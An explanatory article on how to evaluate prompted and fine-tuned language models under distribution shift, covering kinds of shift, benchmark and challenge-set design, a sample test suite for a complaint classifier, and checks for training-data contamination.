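# Out-of-distribution evaluation of prompted and fine-tuned language models

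## Prompting, fine-tuning and distribution shift

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. It writes by picking one token after another. Developers first train it on a vast and varied body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Anyone who wants to use the model for a particular job can then write a prompt that describes the job, which leaves the model unchanged, or fine-tune it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the job, which changes its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output.

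Out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation measures how well an adapted model performs on inputs that differ in some stated respect from the examples used to adapt it. In-distribution (ID) inputs share those examples' source, format and task. OOD performance matters because the inputs a model receives in real use rarely resemble its training set for long. If a model is fine-tuned on one year's customer complaints, for example, the next year's complaints will mention new products and use new slang.

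Researchers disagree about whether prompting or fine-tuning performs better under distribution shift. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, reviewed earlier comparisons and found that about as many favoured one method as the other. They attributed much of the disagreement to unequal conditions, such as different numbers of examples or a single pass of training.

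### Ways of adapting a model

Natural language inference is a convenient example. The model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as following from the premise (entailment), conflicting with it (contradiction) or doing neither (neutral). In one pair from MultiNLI, a widely used dataset for the task, the hypothesis "Fun for only children" contradicts the premise "Fun for adults and children".

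In zero-shot prompting, the model receives only an instruction and the test pair. The instruction might ask for one of three labels and define each in a line. A base model often continues the text instead of answering, so many zero-shot tests use an instruction-tuned model, which its developer has already fine-tuned to follow requests in general. In-context learning (ICL) adds material to the prompt, usually a few labeled pairs. Like zero-shot prompting, it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues compare ICL to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one.

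Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a dataset D of inputs x with reference answers y. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard loss, the negative log-likelihood of the reference answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to the t-th token of the answer, given the input and the answer's earlier tokens. Suppose the label is a single token and the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.4 on the pair above. The loss on that pair is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability, and at 0.9 the loss is about 0.11. If the reference answer also contains a chain of thought (written reasoning before the label), the sum includes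 every token of that reasoning, and the model learns to reproduce its particular wording. Because the average covers only D, the formula doesn't constrain the model's behaviour on any other input, so OOD behaviour has to be tested separately.

Updating every weight takes a lot of compute and memory, so many teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a correction BA of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of almost 17 million. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) found that LoRA and similar methods were about as robust as full fine-tuning on question answering, although freezing most of the weights might be expected to preserve more of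 a model's original breadth.

In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model learns from its own answers rather than from a reference text. A scoring rule r rates the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Formally, training raises the expected score E[r(x, y)], where y is drawn from the model. For the inference task, the rule could give 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise, so training would reinforce any line of reasoning that ends in the correct label, whatever its wording. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that whether SFT generalises depends on the length of training, the data and the base model. They therefore dispute the first half of the popular slogan that SFT memorises while RL generalises.

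### What can shift

Let P(x, y) be the distribution of inputs and labels in training and Q(x, y) the distribution in testing. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a distribution shift as P ≠ Q. This definition is broad, and researchers usually divide shifts further by which part of the joint distribution changed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out the standard division.

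Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and labels does not: P(x) ≠ Q(x), but P(y|x) = Q(y|x). *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2023) cites models that were trained for natural language inference on MultiNLI's ten genres and generalised poorly to SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. The two datasets contain different kinds of sentences, but the definition of entailment is nominally the same.

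Label shift changes how common each label is, P(y) ≠ Q(y), but not the distribution of inputs given each label, P(x|y) = Q(x|y). For example, a training set might be split evenly among entailment, neutral and contradiction, while the test set contains the same kinds of pairs but 90% of them are neutral. A model that has learned the even split will tend to predict entailment and contradiction too often on the test set.

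In the remaining case, the rule that maps inputs to labels changes, so P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x), often while P(x) stays the same. Another MultiNLI pair has the premise "One of our number will carry out your instructions minutely" and the hypothesis "A member of my team will execute your orders with immense precision". The pair is labelled entailment in MultiNLI. Under a stricter guideline, annotators could label the same pair neutral, because "our number" need not be "my team".

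Most authors call this last case concept shift, but the terminology varies. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a taxonomy built on 449 papers, uses "label shift" for a change in P(y|x). *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) notes that some writers use "concept shift" for any distribution shift. It is safer to rely on a study's formula, or on its examples if it gives no formula, than on the term it uses.

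A changed rule also raises a problem of fairness that the other shifts do not. Hupkes and colleagues point out that if the same input has contradictory labels in training and test, it is unclear what a good answer would be. No model can predict that the guideline has become stricter. Writing the new rule into the prompt solves this problem. The instruction is then part of x, so the change in P(y|x) becomes a change in the input, which a model can in principle handle without retraining. A test of a changed rule is therefore partly a test of whether the model still follows its instructions, which is fair for both fine-tuned and prompted models.

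### Near and far shifts

The formal types do not settle how far a test lies from the training data. A rough ordering, again for the inference task, runs from near to far:

| Shift | Example, for a model trained on news sentences | What mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| New topic | Pairs from medical notes | P(x) |
| New wording | The same pairs in paraphrase, or under a reworded instruction | P(x) |
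| New rule | A stricter definition of entailment, stated in the prompt | P(y\|x), or P(x) if the instruction counts as input |
| Harder instances | Page-long premises, or conclusions that take several steps | P(x) |
| Unseen task type | "Summarise the premise" | Both |

This rule of thumb has exceptions. A change of wording can reduce performance more than a change of topic if it removes a shortcut the model relies on. Li and colleagues report that annotators often produced contradictions by negating the premise, and models came to treat words such as "no" and "never" as signs of contradiction. Such a model will misclassify entailed pairs that contain "never", even on the topic it was trained on. The size of the shift also matters within a row. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes language models as fairly resilient to mild changes of input but liable to abrupt drops on another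 language or highly specialised jargon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the interaction protocol and the scoring rule, as well as the sentences, as part of the distribution on which a language model is evaluated.

The distance between training and test data is easier to control in artificial languages. Ghosh and colleagues trained and prompted models with strings from an invented grammar, then built five more grammars by altering one production rule after another (for instance, changing "6 5" to "5 6"). Fine-tuning beat ICL on new strings from the original grammar in most models. On the altered grammars the two did equally well, and both generalised only to those close to the original. When the same team used MultiNLI and treated a change of genre as "OOD", fine-tuning beat ICL on both in-distribution and OOD data. They read this as a sign of how ambiguous "OOD" is in natural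 language. Another possible explanation is that a change of genre was hardly a shift for these models. Either way, readers learn little from the label "OOD" unless they also know what differs and by how much.

### Two meanings of overfitting

People use "overfitting" for two different failures, and a check for one can miss the other.

In textbook overfitting, the model fits the quirks of its particular training pairs, so the training loss keeps falling while the score on new pairs from the same source gets worse. A held-out ID set is enough to detect this. Specialisation is harder to detect because OOD scores fall while the ID score stays high or keeps rising, so a held-out ID set shows no problem.

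Ren and colleagues lowered a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) scores by training it too aggressively. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written solutions. Eight passes with a gradually falling learning rate (the size of each weight update) caused no pronounced problems. When they switched to sixteen passes at a constant rate, scores on part of the OOD suite declined late in training. When they also doubled the rate, OOD scores dropped broadly and mathematics scores fell too.

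Milder fine-tuning can also specialise a model. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes models trained with LoRA on 5,000 pairs of examples to detect false or unsupported statements. They improved on the study's own test set, which shared no items with the training data. On outside benchmarks, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on records of AI agents at work. The paper suggests, but does not test, that differences in error types and context complexity caused these results. A single average over the outside benchmarks would have hidden the differences between them.

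A wide gap between ID and OOD scores does not by itself show that fine-tuning hurt OOD performance. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score from 70 to 90 on ID pairs and from 60 to 70 on OOD pairs. The gap doubles from 10 points to 20, even though the model improved on both. Awadalla and colleagues, who evaluated more than 350 models, found a somewhat similar pattern. The model with the best score on SQuAD, the dataset used for adaptation, beat the best ICL model there by more than 10 percentage points, but the two scored about the same on 15 other question-answering datasets. Fine-tuning's advantage did not carry over to those datasets, which is a real limitation, but showing that fine-tuning lowered OOD performance would require the same model's OOD score before fine-tuning.

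### Acquisition and retention

Researchers can also use that earlier score to separate two questions that studies often treat as one. Acquisition refers to whether training on task A helps with task B, and retention refers to whether the model keeps the abilities it had before training on A. In the inference example, better paraphrase detection after training would be acquisition, and losing the ability to translate would be a failure of retention.

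The same training run can improve a model on one test and worsen it on another, so whether SFT appears to generalise or to degrade the model can depend on the test used. Ren and colleagues trained another base model, InternLM2.5-20B, on the same mathematics data. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 20.9% to 41.4%. Each question has four options, so the model started no better than guessing, and the rise is a fairly pure case of acquisition. Over the same training, its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 51.1% to 46.9%.

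The same authors observe that many comparisons of SFT with RL are about retention and start from instruction-tuned models, yet readers take them as evidence about generalisation more broadly. The starting model matters because an instruction-tuned model usually has more instruction-following skill to lose.

### What "out of distribution" means without a training set

In any comparison of prompting with fine-tuning, "OOD" has a clear meaning only for the fine-tuned model, where it means different from a known set of task examples. A zero-shot model has learned only from its pretraining data and any data its developer used for instruction tuning, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. Medical notes are OOD for a model fine-tuned on news, but they may resemble the zero-shot model's training data as much as news does, or more.

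Hupkes and colleagues' taxonomy separates shifts between fine-tuning data and test data from shifts between pretraining data and test data. It puts in-context learning (ICL) in the second category, with an empty training set. They found that researchers testing the second kind of shift often assume it exists without checking. Awadalla and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty, and call SQuAD "in-distribution" for all their models except the zero-shot ones. ICL falls somewhat awkwardly between fine-tuning and zero-shot prompting, because its solved examples are known and a test can differ from them, but there are few examples and the model's weights never change.

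The choice of ID reference can change which models look more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, testing both groups on a third set of images. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet accuracy was the ID reference, but the order reversed when the reference was YFCC accuracy. Models score lower on a reference they were not trained on, which lowers the OOD accuracy expected of them and makes them look more robust.

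A zero-shot model that scores the same on two inference datasets has not necessarily generalised across a shift. The datasets may be equally hard, or the pretraining text may have covered both, or even contained the test items themselves (contamination). Yu, Liu and colleagues regard the definition of a shift for a strong pretrained model as an open problem. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing prompted and fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Both versions share the same unknown pretraining, so if they receive the same test prompts, a difference between their scores on the medical notes reflects the effect of fine-tuning.

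## Building the test suite

Suppose an online shop fine-tunes a model on last year's web-form complaints to label each one as a billing, delivery or product problem. The shop wants to know whether this model or a prompted one will perform better next year. To test this, it first has to list what will be different. It will sell new products, it may start to transcribe phone calls, and the billing department may hand some of its cases to delivery. A model can handle one of these shifts and fail on another, so each needs its own test set.

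Once the team has named a shift, it finds or writes inputs that differ from the training data in that respect. It keeps everything else as close to the training data as it can, including the possible labels and their proportions, the length of the inputs and the scoring rule. This is the hard part, and many misleading results come from a second, unintended change. The team then measures how far the new inputs are from the old ones, because a high score means little if the inputs barely shifted.

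### Existing datasets for the same task

The easiest OOD test to build uses a dataset that other people have already labelled for the same task. For example, a team that trained a sentiment model on Amazon reviews can test it on tweets such as "battery dead by noon, again", where the correct label is negative. But two datasets with different names can contain much the same kind of text, in which case the test is hardly OOD.

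Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, found that earlier benchmarks often paired similar datasets, such as the sentiment datasets IMDb and SST, which both consist of movie reviews. The team built a suite called BOSS using three selection rules. The training dataset must be large and varied. The out-of-distribution datasets must come from different sources and differ in meaning from the training data. Among the remaining candidates, the team prefers the one on which a model trained on the chosen training dataset loses the most accuracy.

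For sentiment, they started with seven datasets and chose Amazon for training because it covers 29 product categories. To compare the datasets, they turned every text into a vector with SimCSE, a model that gives sentences of similar meaning similar vectors. They averaged the vectors within each dataset and took the cosine between the averages, scaled so that 100 means identical. They then fine-tuned T5-large, a fairly small Google language model, on the Amazon reviews and tested it on all seven datasets.

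| Dataset | Source | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy of the Amazon-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 100 | 90.9% |
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6% |
| DynaSent | Adversarial sentences | 57.3 | 47.4% |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 49.2 | 89.3% |
| IMDb | Movie reviews | 36.7 | 92.7% |
| SST | Movie reviews | 33.7 | 75.2% |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9% |

They kept DynaSent, SemEval and SST as OOD sets. DSC and IMDb have no neutral reviews, which probably made them easier and helps explain why the model scored higher on them than on Amazon itself. Distance in meaning is also a poor guide to difficulty. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than Yelp is, yet the model's accuracy was lowest on DynaSent. Its makers had people write sentences to fool a model, so a low score on it reflects that selection as well as the new source.

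The finished suite covers five tasks, each with one ID dataset and three OOD datasets. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) still lists it as a notable effort. Yuan and colleagues used the suite to compare small models fine-tuned on each ID dataset with larger prompted models. The fine-tuned models outscored text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model given ID examples in its prompt, on all five ID datasets, with 89.4% against 71.2% on MultiNLI. The prompted model scored higher on 9 of the 15 OOD datasets, sometimes by a wide margin (74.9% against 47.4% on DynaSent), but lower on all three for named-entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, places and the like. The team recommended fine-tuning for ID inputs, given enough data, and prompting a large model for OOD inputs.

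That advice goes slightly beyond what the comparison supports. The team chose the OOD datasets partly because a fine-tuned model did badly on them, but didn't select for datasets where prompted models did badly. The prompted and fine-tuned models in the comparison also had different base models. The team prompted only one base model, T5-3B, with examples and also fine-tuned it on the full data. Fine-tuning did better on 13 of the 15 OOD datasets. But T5-3B was very weak when prompted (it scored zero on every named-entity dataset), so this result doesn't show which method is better for a base model that is good at in-context learning.

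Label proportions can mislead too. For toxic comments, BOSS uses Civil Comments as the ID dataset and AdvCivil, an adversarial set built from it, as one of the OOD sets. With zero-shot prompting, T0-3B scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B with in-context examples scored 89.7% and 20.2%, respectively. On each dataset the two models' scores add up to about 100%, as you would expect if T0-3B labeled nearly every comment toxic and LLaMA-7B labeled almost none toxic. If so, neither pair of scores reflects much about distribution shift. Using equal numbers of each label, or reporting a separate score for each label, would expose the problem.

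A single OOD dataset also cannot represent the others. When the team varied the size and training of its fine-tuned models, OOD scores rose with ID scores on most pairs of datasets. But as scores on MultiNLI rose, scores on ANLI, an adversarial inference set, first fell and then rose. Scores on AdvCivil kept falling as ID scores rose.

### Challenge sets

When a model's performance drops on a natural dataset, the drop alone does not show why. To test a suspected cause, usually a shortcut that works on the training data, researchers build a challenge set of items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

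McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference models answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. This shortcut usually works on MultiNLI's training set, where they counted 2,158 pairs on which it gives the right answer and 261 on which it does not. Their challenge set, HANS, includes the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". The shortcut predicts entailment, but the correct label is non-entailment because the actor paid the doctor.

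HANS has 30,000 such pairs, which the team generated from 30 sentence templates. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of them. The four models the team trained on MultiNLI, including Google's BERT, got nearly all of that half right but mostly scored below 10% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues point out that template-built sets also change the syntax of the text, which could lower scores by itself. The half that agrees with the shortcut controls for this, since its sentences are just as artificial. It also helps to report the halves separately, because a score near 100% and one near zero average out at about 50%, which looks like guessing.

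A good HANS score can mislead if the training data contained similar examples. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size, most of the models did very well on HANS. When they left some templates out of the added data, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, probably because the added data still contained many passive sentences that do not. It seems to have replaced the old shortcut with a new one, in which a passive premise means non-entailment. Some HANS items are also hard. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample, and linguists averaged 97%. However, the crowd workers did about equally well on both labels, unlike the models.

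*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applies the same idea to paraphrase detection. It targets the shortcut of calling two sentences paraphrases because they share most of their words. One item pairs "Can a bad person become good?" with "Can a good person become bad?", which has the same words but a different meaning. A program made such pairs by swapping words of the same type and keeping only fluent results. To get true paraphrases with a different word order, the team also translated sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair.

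BERT, fine-tuned on pairs of questions from the website Quora, scored over 90% on other Quora pairs but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora text. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised the second score to 85% without lowering the first. The 33% should be reported with a baseline, because only 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases. A model that always answers "paraphrase" would score about 31%, barely below BERT, while one that always answers "not a paraphrase" would score about 69% and appear twice as good as BERT.

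Both sets target shortcuts that a model learns from a particular training set. A suite that tests only for these shortcuts will make a prompted model look too robust in comparison with a fine-tuned one. A zero-shot model that never trained on MultiNLI is less likely to rely on word overlap, but it may have other biases, such as favoring whichever label the prompt lists first. Reordering the labels in the instruction is an easy way to test for that bias.

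### Changed rules and harder instances

To test a changed rule, the team keeps the inputs and rewrites the instruction. Suppose the shop's training data labels disputes over delivery charges as billing problems, and the new instruction assigns them to delivery. A test item might be "You charged me £8 for delivery that your site called free". A model that follows the instruction answers "delivery", and one that only repeats what it learned in training answers "billing".

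Most complaints have the same label under both rules. If the new rule changes the label of one complaint in ten, a model that ignores the instruction can still score 90%. The test set should therefore consist mainly of complaints on which the rules disagree, and the team should count answers that match the old rule separately from other errors. The new rule may also be harder to apply, and running the base model under both instructions gives a rough estimate of how much harder. Researchers often use games for this kind of test, such as the card game GeneralPoints and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, because a program can check every answer. Some also replace familiar names with nonsense words so that memorised facts don't help.

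Harder instances apply the same rule to more demanding items. The shop could place a complaint inside a thread of fifteen emails, or write one whose label depends on two facts in different sentences. Length and the number of reasoning steps tend to rise together, so a drop in the score could come from either. The shop can separate the two by adding irrelevant text to easy items until they are as long as the hard ones. Several levels of difficulty also help, because a single hard set can't distinguish the models if both score near zero on it.

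### Unseen task types

All the tests so far use the same kind of task that the model trained on. A more distant test leaves a whole kind of task out of the training data and then evaluates the model on it. Two studies from 2021 established this approach.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. They fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on tasks phrased as instructions and called the result FLAN. A dataset counted as unseen only if the training data contained nothing from its cluster, so the team had to train a separate model for each cluster it tested. When testing natural language inference, the team also excluded the paraphrase cluster from training because the two tasks are similar. Google Research's *Introducing FLAN* explains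 that the team held out whole clusters because training on one question-answering dataset might help with another.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) used a similar design for T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. It held out four types of task, including inference. One inference template reads: "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" T0 had trained on many other questions in plain English but on no inference data, so a correct answer could not come from practice at inference during fine-tuning.

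In both studies, training on some tasks helped with others. FLAN improved on zero-shot prompting on 21 of 25 tasks, according to Google Research. The gains were weakest on commonsense and coreference tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds little. FLAN beat its base model on only three of these seven tasks. T0 beat its base model on every held-out dataset, and it matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model about 16 times its size, on 9 of 11.

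Wei and colleagues held out three clusters of tasks and trained FLAN on one to seven others. The average score on the held-out tasks rose as they added clusters and had not levelled off at seven, although the sentiment cluster contributed almost nothing. Model size mattered even more than the number of clusters. Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for models with 8 billion or fewer. The team suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity. However, T0 benefited from similar training at 11 billion parameters, with a different architecture and more varied prompts, so there is no reason to treat FLAN's threshold as a general law.

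Sanh and colleagues found that training on more prompt phrasings per dataset raised the median score on held-out tasks and narrowed the spread of scores between phrasings. They reported the median over all test phrasings instead of choosing the best one, which is a good practice for any test suite.

These results come from models trained on dozens of tasks, so they are weak evidence about a model trained only on complaints, which neither study tested. The boundary between task types is also a judgement call. Wei and colleagues concede that their clusters are partly subjective, and Sanh and colleagues held out sentence completion because it may be too similar to natural language inference. Developers have usually trained current instruction-tuned models on most of these task types, so a team that starts from such a model can claim only that a task is absent from its own fine-tuning data.

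More recent work uses both strict and loose versions of the design. *Beyond instruction-conditioning, MoTE* (2025) tested embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison, on four task types absent from training. A model with separate parameters for each training task beat one that relies on instructions alone by about two points on similarity and on summarisation, but both did worse than an embedding model with no specialisation on re-ranking search results. *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (2025) describes a looser test, which trains on three of four clinical datasets and holds out the fourth. Under FLAN's definition, the fourth would count as unseen only if it also belonged to a different task type.

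### Splits of real user prompts

Researchers choose the shifts in all these suites, but logs of real use show which shifts actually occur. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided WildChat, a public collection of about a million queries to OpenAI models, by time, by user group (how early people joined and how often they wrote) and by place. Their framework, LENS, has 192 settings, of which 64 are for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for places. One setting uses training prompts from Tokyo and test prompts from California. They fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 training sets, which produced 81 models.

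They measured the size of each shift mainly with MAUVE, a score for how similar two collections of text are. MAUVE turns each text into a vector and groups the vectors into clusters. Each collection then becomes a list of proportions, P or Q, that gives the share of its texts in each cluster. The method mixes the two lists in every ratio λ between 0 and 1 and measures how far each list lies from the mixture:

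$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q, \qquad \left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\right)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, and c is a scaling constant. As λ varies, the pair of numbers on the right traces a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. Scores range from close to 0 for collections with no clusters in common to 1 for identical collections. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other, which shows how much difference chance alone produces. The average scores were 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 across time and 0.05 between places.

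To measure harm, Seegmiller and Preum compared each model with what they call an oracle, which had the same base model but was trained on prompts from the target group that did not appear in the test. Both models answered the same test prompts, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which answer was better. The reported 73% average loss is the share of these comparisons that the model with the shifted training data lost. It doesn't measure a drop in accuracy, since a model can lose most comparisons by a small margin.

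The results also differed widely between kinds of shift, which the average doesn't show. Across time, the models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, and most of the rest were ties. Two equally good models would each have lost about 41%, so this is a small deficit. The models lost 87% of comparisons between user groups and 88% between places, and won 1 or 2%. Yet MAUVE showed less shift between user groups than across time, so it did not predict which kind of shift would hurt performance most.

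The design may be part of the explanation. In the time settings, both models' training data came from the same early months, whereas in the other settings it came from separate groups. Heavy users also often send variations of one template. Exact duplicates were removed, but the rival may still have trained on near copies of some test prompts.

LENS fine-tuned every model it tested, so it had no prompted-only arm. Its results therefore show how much worse a model does when trained on the wrong group's prompts. To find out whether a prompted model would have done better than either fine-tuned model, a team could have the same judge compare a prompted version of the base model with them on the same test prompts.

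### A small suite for one task

A reasonable suite for the online shop might start from the training data, which are 5,000 complaints from last year's web form, labelled as billing, delivery or product.

| Test set | Size | How the team makes it | Shift it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,000 | Complaints held back from the same form and months | None |
| Next quarter | 1,000 | Web-form complaints from the three months after the training data | Time, including new products |
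| Phone calls | 600 | Transcripts, sampled to match the control's share of each label | Source and style of text |
| New wording | 400, each under 3 instructions | Control complaints with a reworded instruction | Wording of the instruction |
| "Refund" items | 400 | Half are billing complaints that mention a refund, half are other complaints that do | A keyword shortcut |
| New rule | 400 | Disputes over delivery charges, run under the old and the new instruction | The labelling rule |
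| Long threads | 400 | Control complaints placed inside fifteen-email threads | Length of input |
| Summaries | 300 | Control complaints with a request for a one-sentence summary | Task type |

The "refund" set assumes that the word appears mostly in billing complaints in the training data, which the team should check by counting. One item could be "I don't want a refund, I want a kettle that doesn't leak", which should be labelled product. The new-wording, long-thread and summary sets reuse control complaints, so the team has to label 3,400 complaints in all. Scores on the new-wording and long-thread sets can be compared directly with control scores on the same complaints. The summaries need their own scoring method, and the prompted version's score on them is the natural reference.

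These sizes are large enough to show moderate differences. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, a set of 400 items will usually give a score within about 4 points of it, and a set of 1,000 within about 2.5. Smaller sets are enough to find large failures, such as never applying the new rule.

MAUVE is suitable for measuring the shift in the next-quarter and phone sets. The team should compare each set with an equally large sample of training complaints, and compare two random samples of training complaints with each other to get a baseline. MAUVE isn't useful for the new rule, because the same complaints appear under both instructions. The size of that shift is the share of items whose correct label changes, which is 100% by design. For the "refund" set, the team should compare how often complaints containing the word have a billing label in training and in the test, where the rate is half.

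A team that can build only part of this test suite should keep the control set and the test sets for the changes it expects. If it has no plans to transcribe phone calls, it can leave out the phone set.

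## Checking that the test is really unseen

The online shop can make sure that none of its test complaints appear in its fine-tuning data, but it can't do the same for the base model's pretraining text, which may run to trillions of tokens. If the shop borrows a public dataset of complaints for its suite, the model may already have trained on it, labels included. In that case, the dataset would still differ from the shop's 5,000 training complaints, but a high score would no longer show that the model can handle new material.

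### What counts as exposure

An exact duplicate is a training text that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate has different wording but poses the same problem, so a model that learns to solve one can solve the other. For the complaint "You charged me £8 for delivery that your site called free", a semantic duplicate might be "The website promised free shipping and then billed me eight pounds". In task contamination, the training data contain examples of the task, such as other complaints sorted by department, but none that match a test item.

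Researchers disagree about whether familiarity with a task should count as contamination. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) cites work that treats prior understanding of a task as legitimate. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts prior access as contamination when it lets a model reach the score by some route other than the claimed ability. This criterion is sensible, and whether it excludes familiarity depends on the claim being tested. The shop only wants to know which model will label next year's complaints better, so it benefits if the base model has already been trained on similar complaints. A researcher who claims that a model can handle an unseen type of task has to rule out such training.

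### Early zero-shot claims

A model that has trained on solved examples of a task is not really zero-shot on it, even if the prompt contains no examples. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, examined this problem in 12 models released between 2020 and 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-3 series and open models such as LLaMA and Vicuna. The models were much more likely to beat the majority baseline (always giving the most common label) on datasets released before their training data was collected than on datasets released afterwards. Where Li and Flanigan saw no possibility of task contamination, the models rarely beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

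Fine-tuned models' scores on the same datasets did not correlate with release year, which suggests that the newer datasets are not simply harder. A search of two models' instruction-tuning data found 33 examples in Vicuna's that looked like RTE, an entailment dataset, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher on RTE than LLaMA, the model it was fine-tuned from. But Vicuna also gained 10.3 points on StrategyQA, for which the search found no examples, so instruction tuning probably helped in other ways too. We can infer little from these results about how current models do on new tasks, but they are a good reason to ask for evidence when a paper calls a score zero-shot.

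### Soft contamination

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for semantic duplicates of test items in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They converted all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining text into vectors. For each test item, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge up to 100 candidates per dataset, drawn from the closest 0.1% of training texts. On 190 pairs they had labelled by hand, the model accepted few false duplicates but missed up to 30% of some kinds of real ones, so the true duplication rates are probably higher than the reported ones.

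The search found semantic duplicates of every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does so, as any large collection of code probably would. The search found no duplicates of MuSR's murder mysteries. Olmo 3's RL data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, an error that the developers have since fixed. None of the published decontamination methods that the team ran on the MBPP and CodeForces duplicates removed more than 6.5% of them.

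To measure how training on duplicates of test items affects scores, researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items. They then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark.

| Benchmark | Score before | Duplicates used | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
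| MuSR | 66.0% | Exact | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR | 66.0% | Semantic (story rewritten) | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | Exact | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | Semantic (paraphrased) | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | Exact | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | Semantic (new solutions) | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

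On MuSR, training on duplicates of one half raised scores on both halves by about 20 points. The team calls this shallow generalisation because scores improved across the whole benchmark but not on a related one. Ordinary fine-tuning on in-distribution data has the same effect. So if the pretraining text contains enough semantic duplicates of a benchmark, the benchmark is effectively in-distribution for the base model, whatever the fine-tuning data.

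The pattern is less clear outside MuSR. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and on MBPP they also raised the score on the related benchmark. MuSR's related benchmark was so hard that the model scored near chance on it, so transfer would have been hard to detect. The training answers also included reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, and a better teacher model led to larger gains, so the duplicates may not account for all of the improvement.

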